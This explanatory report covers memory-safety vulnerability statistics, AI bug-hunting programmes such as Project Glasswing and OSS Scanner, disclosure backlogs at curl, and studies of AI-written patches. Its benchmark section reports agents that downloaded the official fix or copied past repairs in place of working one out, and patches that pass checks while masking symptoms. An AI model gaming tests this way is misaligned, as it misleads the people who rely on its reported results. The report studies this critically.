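CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, whether or not a patch existed at the time. MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the CVE system, sorted a year's entries by type. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) lists 32 flaws under three types of memory error, and 20 under command injection, the most common single type. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) gives the total as 182, so memory errors made up at least about 18%. The real share is probably higher, because the top ten leaves out rarer types and vague reports are hard to classify.

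The same list shows how much depends on which software is examined, and what is true of a phone's operating system may be quite wrong for the software on a company's servers. Gaynor argued that flaws peculiar to memory-safe languages are too rare to matter, since Android had perhaps a dozen cases in its history of unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds data sent by an outsider and can end up running the outsider's instructions. But MITRE counted 11 of these among the exploited flaws, almost as many as the 12 in which a program wrote past the end of its memory.

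*Rust Won't Save Us* (Hanley, 2024) examined the 41 most severe flaws added to CISA's catalogue between January 2023 and January 2024. About 20% were memory errors. Nearly half were dangerous functions that developers had left open to anyone, such as a setup page that let a stranger create a new administrator. However, attackers had used three quarters of the memory errors as zero-days, so memory errors may cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

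In an article published by the programmers' association ACCU, the prominent C++ expert Herb Sutter calls the 70% figure misleading because most of the weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous don't involve memory safety. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* covers vulnerabilities in general. Its top four all concern websites or missing permission checks, and writing outside the bounds of a memory buffer is fifth.

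None of these percentages measures the share of attacks that exploit memory errors. Criminals may use one flaw once or ten thousand times, and they need no flaw if they have a stolen password. Bradley and Sastry, who rely on the 70% figure, accept that many attackers trick people instead of exploiting memory errors. For an ordinary company, memory errors probably cause a fifth to a third of the software flaws that attackers use. The share is higher for phones and browsers.

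### Exposure, privilege and reuse

Even a perfect line count would be a poor measure of the hardening work needed, because attackers can't reach most lines and would gain little from many of the lines they can reach. CISA's count includes test code that never runs on a customer's computer. The Heartbleed flaw was one missing bounds check in a library that now has about a million lines.

Exposure to the internet matters far more than size. Of the 43 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues found in business products in 2025, 21 were in security and networking products, the category that includes firewalls and remote-access equipment. Hanley found that 49% of the severe flaws were in appliances, which are products sold as a ready-made box or its virtual equivalent. Appliances often sit at the edge of a company's network, where anyone can send them traffic, and they usually can't run the monitoring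 software that would notice an intruder. COBOL programs, by contrast, traditionally ran on closed networks, but that protection is weakening. In Mortimer and Airey's survey, 43% of respondents said their COBOL programs already worked with cloud services or would by the end of 2021.

A flaw is also worth more in code with a lot of privilege, meaning power over the rest of the machine. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days in 2025. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Android phones that got through Chrome's defences using a flaw in a graphics library from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A web page could reach the flaw by making the phone draw a picture. Every browser sandbox escape they analysed that year relied on flaws in the operating system or the hardware's software rather than in the sandbox. Rewriting all of Chromium would not have fixed the Qualcomm library, which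 wasn't in CISA's count either.

When many programs reuse the same library, a flaw in it can affect all of them, and so can a repair. A Strange Attractor lists some small libraries that are very widely used. The compression library zlib has 55,000 lines and is in the Linux kernel and many devices. Billions of devices contain libcurl, which transfers data and has 149,000 lines. SQLite, a database in phones and browsers, has 156,000 lines. By the article's figures, the three together are less than 1% of the size of Linux. Bradley and Sastry give the example of dnsmasq, which helps devices find addresses on a network. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers revealed flaws that let attackers run their own code on many home routers. A large part of the world's other software depends on a few hundred shared libraries like these, so it makes sense to harden them before most of the billions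 of lines in the table.

### How to rank critical projects

CISA took its projects from a list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF builds the list by combining expert judgement with a Criticality Score, which is calculated from public signs of activity such as how many people contribute to a project and how often they change it. OpenSSF warns that the score favours projects that are very active on particular code-hosting sites, and that some critical projects will score low. The score is likely to miss small, finished libraries with only one maintainer.

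Bradley and Sastry would weigh a library's popularity and importance for security against the state of its maintenance and the difficulty of translating it. They name dnsmasq, the mail server Exim and the Linux Bluetooth software BlueZ as examples of software that has had problems in the past. Exim ran on 57% of public mail servers in 2019. None of the three is among CISA's 172 projects.

Their method requires libraries with enough automated tests to show that the Rust version behaves like the original, but neglected libraries are less likely to have good tests. Somebody would have to write those tests first, or the project would shift towards libraries that were already in decent shape.

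Counting the programs that depend on each library would be a more direct way to rank libraries, but CISA found a complete count difficult and perhaps impossible. Programming languages record dependencies in several ways, sometimes only in the code itself, and each dependency has its own dependencies. Past attacks are another imperfect guide. In 2025, 20 vendors each had just one zero-day used against their products, which suggests that attackers will try whatever gives them a way in.

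Outsiders can't use most of these methods on private code. They can see which firewalls attackers have broken into, but not which libraries those firewalls contain, how old the copies are or how well anyone has tested them. The makers would have to do that ranking themselves or let someone else examine the code.

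## What has AI bug-hunting found, and how much has been fixed?

Most of the public evidence on AI bug-hunting comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives partner organisations access to Claude Mythos and also searches open-source software itself. By 2 November 2026, this open-source search had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629. Companies searching their own code have found far more flaws, and some have fixed them much faster than volunteer maintainers can.

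### From the scan to the public notice

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. wolfSSL checks the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Mythos Preview built a working exploit that forged certificates wolfSSL would accept. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to any visitor whose device relied on wolfSSL.

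After a model finds a flaw, Anthropic normally passes it to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the software's maintainers receive a detailed report and the usual 90 days to release a patch. wolfSSL's maintainers had patched the certificate flaw by 22 May, and it is now in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-5194.

Until Anthropic can publish a flaw, it lists only a hash in a public ledger. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text.

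About 70% of the CVE entries that Anthropic has published so far describe memory errors, roughly the share that makers of big C and C++ programs reported in earlier years. The wolfSSL flaw was instead a mistake in the logic for checking certificates. The list also includes flaws in dnsmasq and Exim, two of Bradley and Sastry's examples of troubled software.

### What each count covers

In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its model Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but that only 1,094 were high or critical.

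The table shows these figures beside the totals for all severities. The May totals for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, an email that quoted the dashboard at the time.

| Stage | May, high or critical only | May, all severities | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | not given | 6,376 |
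| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | not given | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has produced, before anyone has looked at it. At least 28,000 of November's candidates had neither been checked nor reached a maintainer. The firms check the findings that look most serious first, so although 94% of the checked candidates were real, the same rate can't be assumed for the unchecked ones.

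Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of flaws confirmed as "real" includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they are in code that an attacker can't normally reach.

Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, because some maintainers ask for everything at once. It had sent 3,225 this way by November. Another 1,862 reports had gone through the security firms, which had confirmed more than three times that many findings. Some of the confirmed findings that haven't been reported are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms don't have enough people to report them.

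Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November, though users may not have installed those patches.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and which ones attackers use. Patrick Garrity, a researcher there, has tracked Glasswing since April and thinks the results fall far short of Anthropic's claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. It also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and found that attackers had used two of them.

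The figure of 15 fixes in two months is misleading because Anthropic publishes two counts, and its ledger has trailed its dashboard from the start. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard's count had risen by 208, to 629. The ledger may lag because it marks a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic is ready to publish the details. Even so, 208 patches in two months is slow progress against almost 12,000 new candidates.

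Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to more than 1,600. Most of the jump came from Anthropic marking repeats in its own list, because the ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of the company's findings. Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. That does happen, as Garrity had identified 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

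The criticism of severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's headline counts of serious flaws are therefore too high unless a person has confirmed the ratings.

The count of two exploited flaws is harder to interpret. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) identifies one in Ghost, a publishing system, that lets a stranger query the site's database, and one in Rejetto HFS, a file server, that lets an attacker forge a login session. Garrity reads the low number as evidence that most of Anthropic's discoveries are of little use to attackers. But a successful programme would also produce few exploited flaws, because attackers have less reason to bother with a flaw that a maintainer patches before anyone else hears of it.

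### Anthropic's explanation

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan the code with Claude to find those patches and probably misses some. Anthropic also conceded that it was sending more reports to maintainers who already had too many.

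The argument about time has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 reports made by that date would still have had no known patch in November, more than five months later. Some of those reports were duplicates, false alarms or trivial bugs, so the share of dangerous flaws left open is probably smaller.

A better defence is that open source is only a small part of Glasswing. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in October that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own open-source scanning up to October. Of all these, more than 33,000 were high or critical severity. The figures rest on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. VulnCheck's count of CVEs would miss most of this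 work, since a company can fix its own service without publishing a CVE.

Outsiders cannot check the 129,000 figure, though, and it counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained about this kind of evidence in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He thought there was "something fishy" about so many discoveries and so few patches, and objected to the company withholding the details and asking for trust. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could publish how many flaws its partners have fixed without putting anyone at risk.

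### Owners fix faster than volunteers

AI bug-hunting has produced good results at organisations that both find and fix flaws in their own code. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. In May, Palo Alto Networks issued a security release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

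Anthropic's Claude Security tool searches a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November from all of Anthropic's scanning. Anthropic didn't say how serious the customers' flaws were, so they may have been easier to fix. It attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and confidential exchanges with them. In the spring, some maintainers asked Anthropic for fewer reports because they lacked time.

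### curl and the flood of reports

curl, the project that produces the widely used library libcurl, has documented this overload closely. In September 2025 its seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads it. By October 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, told the project's followers, about ten were arriving each day during the worst week. That is roughly 20 times the earlier rate.

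At first, people sent in AI-written reports that described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and in February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports. Then the reports improved, which made the work harder, because a good report can take hours or days to assess while a made-up one can be dismissed quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, adds that the reports rarely contain a fix, but that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Tools that write patches would therefore save curl only a small part of the work, even if the patches were always right.

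Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the frequent advice to ignore anything produced by AI, saying that the reports are typically accurate and that pretending otherwise would betray curl's users. Instead, since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the change as a survival measure for maintainers close to their limit. Over 90% of reports in recent years were rated below high severity, so curl has given up most of the secrecy that coordinated disclosure normally provides. More people can now help with the public flaws, but attackers can read about them before a patch exists and combine them with others.

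### Scanning by invitation

Human checking had become the slowest step, so Anthropic let maintainers skip it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches a project's code and emails the model's findings to the maintainers without human review. Many reports include a way to reproduce the flaw and a suggested patch. A report has no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later confirms it, and maintainers can pause the reports.

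In an early test, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit to send to maintainers, 11 real but already known, and one invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's raw reports were as good as human reports and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could run immediately.

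curl's experience was worse. It joined at the end of October, and on 5 November a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner itself had rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low and one medium, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports. By VulnCheck's count a few days later, curl had published 34 of the reports, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Of the 25 it had judged, it had rejected three quarters.

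This is consistent with Stenberg's remark that AI reports are usually accurate, because a report can describe a real bug correctly but be wrong that an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg finds AI tools very good at spotting bugs but still weak at understanding the context that determines whether they are exploitable. curl is also one of the most carefully examined C programs, so it has few obvious flaws left. The early test covered only findings that the scanner rated serious.

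The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, tried to supply the missing context before scanning. Seventy-five of its project committees wrote threat models, documents stating which parts of their software matter most, which inputs it trusts by design and which attacks it doesn't try to prevent. Apache then used Claude Mythos 5 to search 230 code repositories over three days in August. Apache's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that there were few false alarms and that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than those without one. Staff ranked the flaws by urgency and attached a draft patch to each before passing them on. Apache hasn't yet said how many its projects have fixed.

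Small projects without a foundation behind them have fewer options. Anthropic says its *OSS Scanner* is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the most neglected libraries. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI gives defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that it had not released to the public as of May. The Hacker News (2026) compares the programme to Anthropic's scheme for vetted professionals. Like Glasswing, Daybreak mainly helps people who have time to search for flaws and deal with what they find.

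### Does the supply of bugs run out?

The backlog would matter less if it were finite and shrinking. Mozilla believes defenders can eventually find all the flaws in a program, while Galois doubts it. One way to test this is capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch more. If many fish in the second catch are marked, the lake can't hold many more fish than they have seen.

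For software, two searches of the same version take the place of the two catches. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, and 40 flaws are on both lists. The first search caught half of the flaws on the second list. If it also caught half of all the flaws in the program, there must be 200. The general formula is

total ≈ (first finds × second finds) ÷ overlap

which here gives 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. Between them the searches found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

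The method assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. Similar AI models break this assumption because they tend to find the same flaws easy to spot. For example, a program might have 500 flaws, 150 easy to find and 350 hard. If two models each find 80% of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones, each finds 120 + 7 = 127 flaws. About 96 easy flaws (80% of 80% of 150) and almost no hard ones will be on both lists. The formula then estimates 127 × 127 ÷ 96, or about 168 flaws in total. The models have found 158 different flaws between them, so the program appears to have 10 left when it actually has 342.

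For the same reason, many duplicate reports are poor evidence that a program is nearly free of flaws. Stenberg says that curl gets duplicates because several people run the same tools. The 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also came from closely related models. Conversely, if two tools specialise in different kinds of flaws, their findings will overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too high.

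A real estimate would need two very different searchers, working separately on the same version before anyone patches it. Nobody has run curl through such a test, but people have searched it again and again:

- In May, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which Stenberg's team confirmed one, with low severity. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes Stenberg's verdict that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".
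- That result prompted others to try. curl's next release listed 18 CVEs, the most in its history. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, had found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl.
- On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security also had an empty list. By the next day AISLE's system had sent in 29 reports, and six became CVEs, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.
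- In late October, curl had 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and OSS Scanner added at least six in November.

AISLE has an obvious stake in these results, but curl's own maintainers decided which reports deserved a CVE. The August result shows that flaws can remain even when one tool, with one set of instructions, finds none. OSS Scanner then found more flaws less than three months after another Anthropic search had found none. It may have used a newer model or better instructions, and some of the flaws may have been in code that curl added after the earlier search.

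Anthropic reports that the best models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If an AI search in early 2025 found no flaws in a program, that is therefore very weak evidence that the program is secure.

Dangerous flaws may run out well before minor ones do. All six of the OSS Scanner findings that curl had confirmed by early November were low severity, and the scanner had rated nothing in its batch above medium, as one would expect if years of auditing had removed most of the serious flaws that current tools can find. Few projects have been audited as heavily as curl, and strong models are still finding critical flaws when they first search the others, as in wolfSSL.

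## Do AI-written patches repair the flaw?

AI systems can now write a patch for most of the flaws they are given, usually in under an hour. The patch nearly always stops the crash that revealed the flaw, but it may leave the cause in place or break something else. Researchers who read patches written by early-2026 models found that 20 to 40% of those that had passed every automatic check were wrong.

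### How automated repair works

A repair system usually starts with an input that crashes a program. It runs an isolated copy of the program on that input to confirm the crash and record which line failed. A model then reads the surrounding code to find the cause, which may be far from that line, and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, runs the project's existing tests and tries the crashing input again. If anything fails, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again.

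Suppose a calendar program sets aside 64 characters of memory for an event's title, and a routine copies titles into that space without checking their length. Someone imports a file containing a 200-character title, and the program crashes. A model changes the import feature to reject titles over 64 characters. The file no longer causes a crash, and the existing tests pass. But emailed invitations use the same copying routine, so an attacker can send the long title by email instead. The check belongs in the copying routine, where it covers both imports and emails. Even there, rejecting long titles instead of shortening them would fix the flaw but could make people miss meetings.

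*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a good patch and a bad one can pass the same automatic checks. An expert can usually tell them apart, but the current backlog of flaws is too large for experts to check every patch.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, was the largest competition for automated repair systems up to that time. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody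 had planted, which DARPA initially counted as 18, with 11 patched. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 in *SoK* (2026), with 12 patched.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the average over all successful tasks, including proving that a flaw exists and judging another tool's report, according to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the security company that came second. It is therefore not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, but this overstates the cost of a patch because the money also paid for finding the flaws and for seven teams doing the same work.

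Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents, along with the inputs that triggered them. Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, wrote patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of those patches (38%) wrong. For the other agent, 26 of 57 patches (46%) were wrong. When a flaw trapped a program in an endless loop, for example, an agent might stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of correcting the condition that should have ended it. The two highest-scoring teams got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

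The winning team repeated the test with newer models in February 2026 and read all 630 patches by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agent correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% of the best agent's and about 40% of the weakest agent's were still wrong.

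Across all the agents, 145 wrong patches had passed the checks. Of these, 55 changed something the program was supposed to do, 38 treated the symptom and left the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. One flaw, in the network analysis program Wireshark, came from trusting a length stated in incoming data, much like Heartbleed. Many agents wrote patches that still used that length.

The organisers chose the planted flaws for variety more than difficulty, so the success rates would probably be lower for complicated ones. Development has continued since the final, and the Open Source Security Foundation says it now hosts two of the resulting tools. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 new flaws in 26 projects, according to its developers. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36, though not necessarily with the tool's own patches.

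### FLAWED, a test on six hard cases

1Password, which makes a password manager, tested AI on more difficult repairs. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, including ones in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The official fix for each changed several files, functions or paths through the code. The researchers chose recent flaws because models may have seen the fixes for older ones in training, Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

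The researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the access that their makers give to approved security professionals. Each model worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of an automatic check, and exploring freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers ran every combination twenty times, which produced 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

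A patch was successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
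| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The models often blocked the route used in the example attack but missed other routes to the same flaw. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, an unsafe component could run a user's text as code. Both models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the text, when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one.

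A mistaken diagnosis in a bug report can be worse for an AI-written patch than no diagnosis. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that the models fixed the flaw 65.0% of the time with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. These rates must include patches with side effects, because even with correct guidance only 31% of patches were free of them. The models often followed incorrect guidance even when their own test runs contradicted it.

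The exact percentages are doubtful because the same two models graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper's own details, notes that the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders relied on an official fix that contained an error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The models made the same error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. Correcting the grades would lower the success rate further. But the blog post also makes the fair criticism that the study didn't compare the models with humans, and the kernel maintainers' own first attempt was faulty.

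Other choices made the models look worse than they might in practice. The researchers used default settings, limited costs and deliberately included bad advice, and 1Password acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have held the tools back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study didn't cover stronger models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also used six flaws chosen for their complexity, so its failure rate can't be applied to ordinary patches. Its results are better evidence of how models fail, particularly by blocking the attack they were shown and overlooking its variants.

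### Why benchmarks overstate repair

Many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, count a flaw as repaired once the crash stops. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measures how misleading this is, using 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, the study used the tests that the maintainers added with the real fix. These check whether the program behaves as intended on inputs similar to the one that crashed it.

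Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' new tests in only 60.7%, so a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. The older Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored 77.7% and 43.8%. The projects' existing tests caught few bad patches, since Opus 4.7's patches passed them 94.6% of the time.

One of the bugs was in a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was of the wrong type. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting any mixture of a number and text. But PHP deliberately allows some mixtures, such as 9.9 and "0", so this patch would break working programs. The patch passes PHP's older tests, and only the maintainers' new test catches the mistake.

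Scores also depend on what the agent is told. Instructions for building and testing the program raised Sonnet 4.0's rate of stopping crashes in C and C++ from 72% to 92%, but only 36% of its patches then passed the maintainers' tests. Instead of working out a repair, one agent with web access downloaded the official fix, and another copied a very similar repair from the project's history. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises buyers of repair tools to ask whether the advertised score included maintainers' tests and whether the agent had internet access.

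Maintainers' tests can reject a sound patch because it behaves slightly differently from the maintainers' own. In a smaller study of 20 real CVEs, giovannigatti (2026) found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points. Errors of that size would explain only a small part of the 30-point gap Le and colleagues found.

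### Patches that maintainers accepted

Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject AI-written patches are another kind of evidence. In its first six months, Google DeepMind's AI agent CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that open-source projects adopted, some of them in programs as large as 4.5 million lines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) says human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The count includes only accepted patches, so it doesn't show how often maintainers rejected CodeMender's work.

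In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that fuzzes open-source programs by running them on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what crashes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how the combined service handles memory errors in C and C++ projects. CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch, and the service checks that the patched program builds, no longer crashes and passes its tests. The service sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. During the trial period, a Google engineer also reads each patch before a maintainer sees it.

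OpenAI and Trail of Bits began a similar effort, Patch the Planet, in June. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits security engineers worked on it full-time with OpenAI's coding agent and its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 publicly proposed changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37 (58%) by 22 June. Many others were still in progress, so the final acceptance rate may be well above that. The accepted changes included new tests and features as well as security fixes. This is good evidence that experts using AI tools can produce changes that maintainers accept, but it is weak evidence about AI working alone.

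### Which checks help, and who still has to read the patch

The simplest improvement is to attack the patched program in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate competition systems retried several inputs that had triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. One team's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted no wrong patches, though its strict filtering and the particular flaws it tackled probably explain much of that result.

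In the calendar example, more attacks could uncover the emailed invitation, but not the missed meetings. To find unwanted side effects, engineers can run the old and new versions on many ordinary inputs and compare the results. Trail of Bits built tools for this during Patch the Planet. Someone still has to decide which differences are intended, so new tests from a maintainer are valuable. A mathematical proof would be a stronger check, but it also requires someone to state correctly what the program should do.

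Having several patches to choose from also helps. Team Atlanta had a model pick the best patch from those written by different agents that had passed the automatic checks. With three candidates, its choices were generally at least as good as the best single agent's, and adding more did not reliably improve them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025) proposes that a model draft marking criteria for each bug, a person correct them once, and a model then judge all the patches. The model's verdicts agreed well with people's, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This saves time when a bug has many patches, but a person still has to understand every bug.

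For now, someone who knows the code should read every AI-written patch before release. Anthropic gave 1Password similar advice, recommending checks that run the program and a final review by experts. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, a company that tests software security, suggested to CyberScoop that 90% of the time the human reviewer might only need to confirm that a separate automatic check had passed. That could be enough for a patch that adds a one-line length check to well-tested code, but the wrong patches in Team Atlanta's study had all already passed automatic checks.

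Review is therefore likely to cost much more than writing the patch. In 1Password's tests, an attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, not counting the work of confirming the patch was right. If AI patches for all 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November passed the automatic checks, and a fifth of them were wrong, maintainers would have to catch about 1,000 bad patches. Missing one could be worse than leaving the flaw unpatched for a while, because attackers study published patches.

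## What does rewriting code in a memory-safe language achieve?

Google's experience with Android is the best evidence that memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors. AI has made it fast to translate existing programs into these languages. One engineer used it to translate Bun, a program of 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. But a translated program can be memory-safe and still do the wrong thing, so the main limit on rewriting is now how well engineers can test the result.

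### How Rust prevents memory errors

Heartbleed came from reading past the end of a piece of data. Another common memory error is use-after-free, in which a program gives back some memory and then goes on using it. By that time the memory may hold something else, perhaps data that an attacker sent. These lines of C contain the error:

```c
char *name = malloc(6);    // ask for six bytes of memory
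strcpy(name, "Alice");
free(name);                // give the memory back
printf("%s\n", name);      // use it anyway
```

Here `name` is a pointer, which means that it holds the address of the text and not the text itself. C compilers accept this code, although some print a warning when the mistake is this obvious. In real programs, the third and fourth lines may be in different files. The Rust compiler rejects the equivalent code:

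```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
drop(name);                // give the memory back
println!("{}", name);      // error: borrow of moved value: `name`
```

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory automatically when the owner goes out of scope. The second line passes ownership of the text to `drop`, which frees it. The variable `name` then owns nothing, so the compiler reports an error and doesn't produce a program.

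Code often needs to use a value without owning it, which Rust calls borrowing. At any moment, either several parts of a program can borrow a value to read it, or one part can borrow it to change it. No borrower may keep the value longer than its owner does. Suppose one part of a program holds the address of the third item in a list while another part adds items. If the list outgrows its space, the program moves it elsewhere, and the old address points to freed memory. Rust rejects such a program because one part changes the list while another is still reading it.

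The compiler can't always know how long a list will be, so Rust catches errors like Heartbleed's with bounds checks while the program runs.

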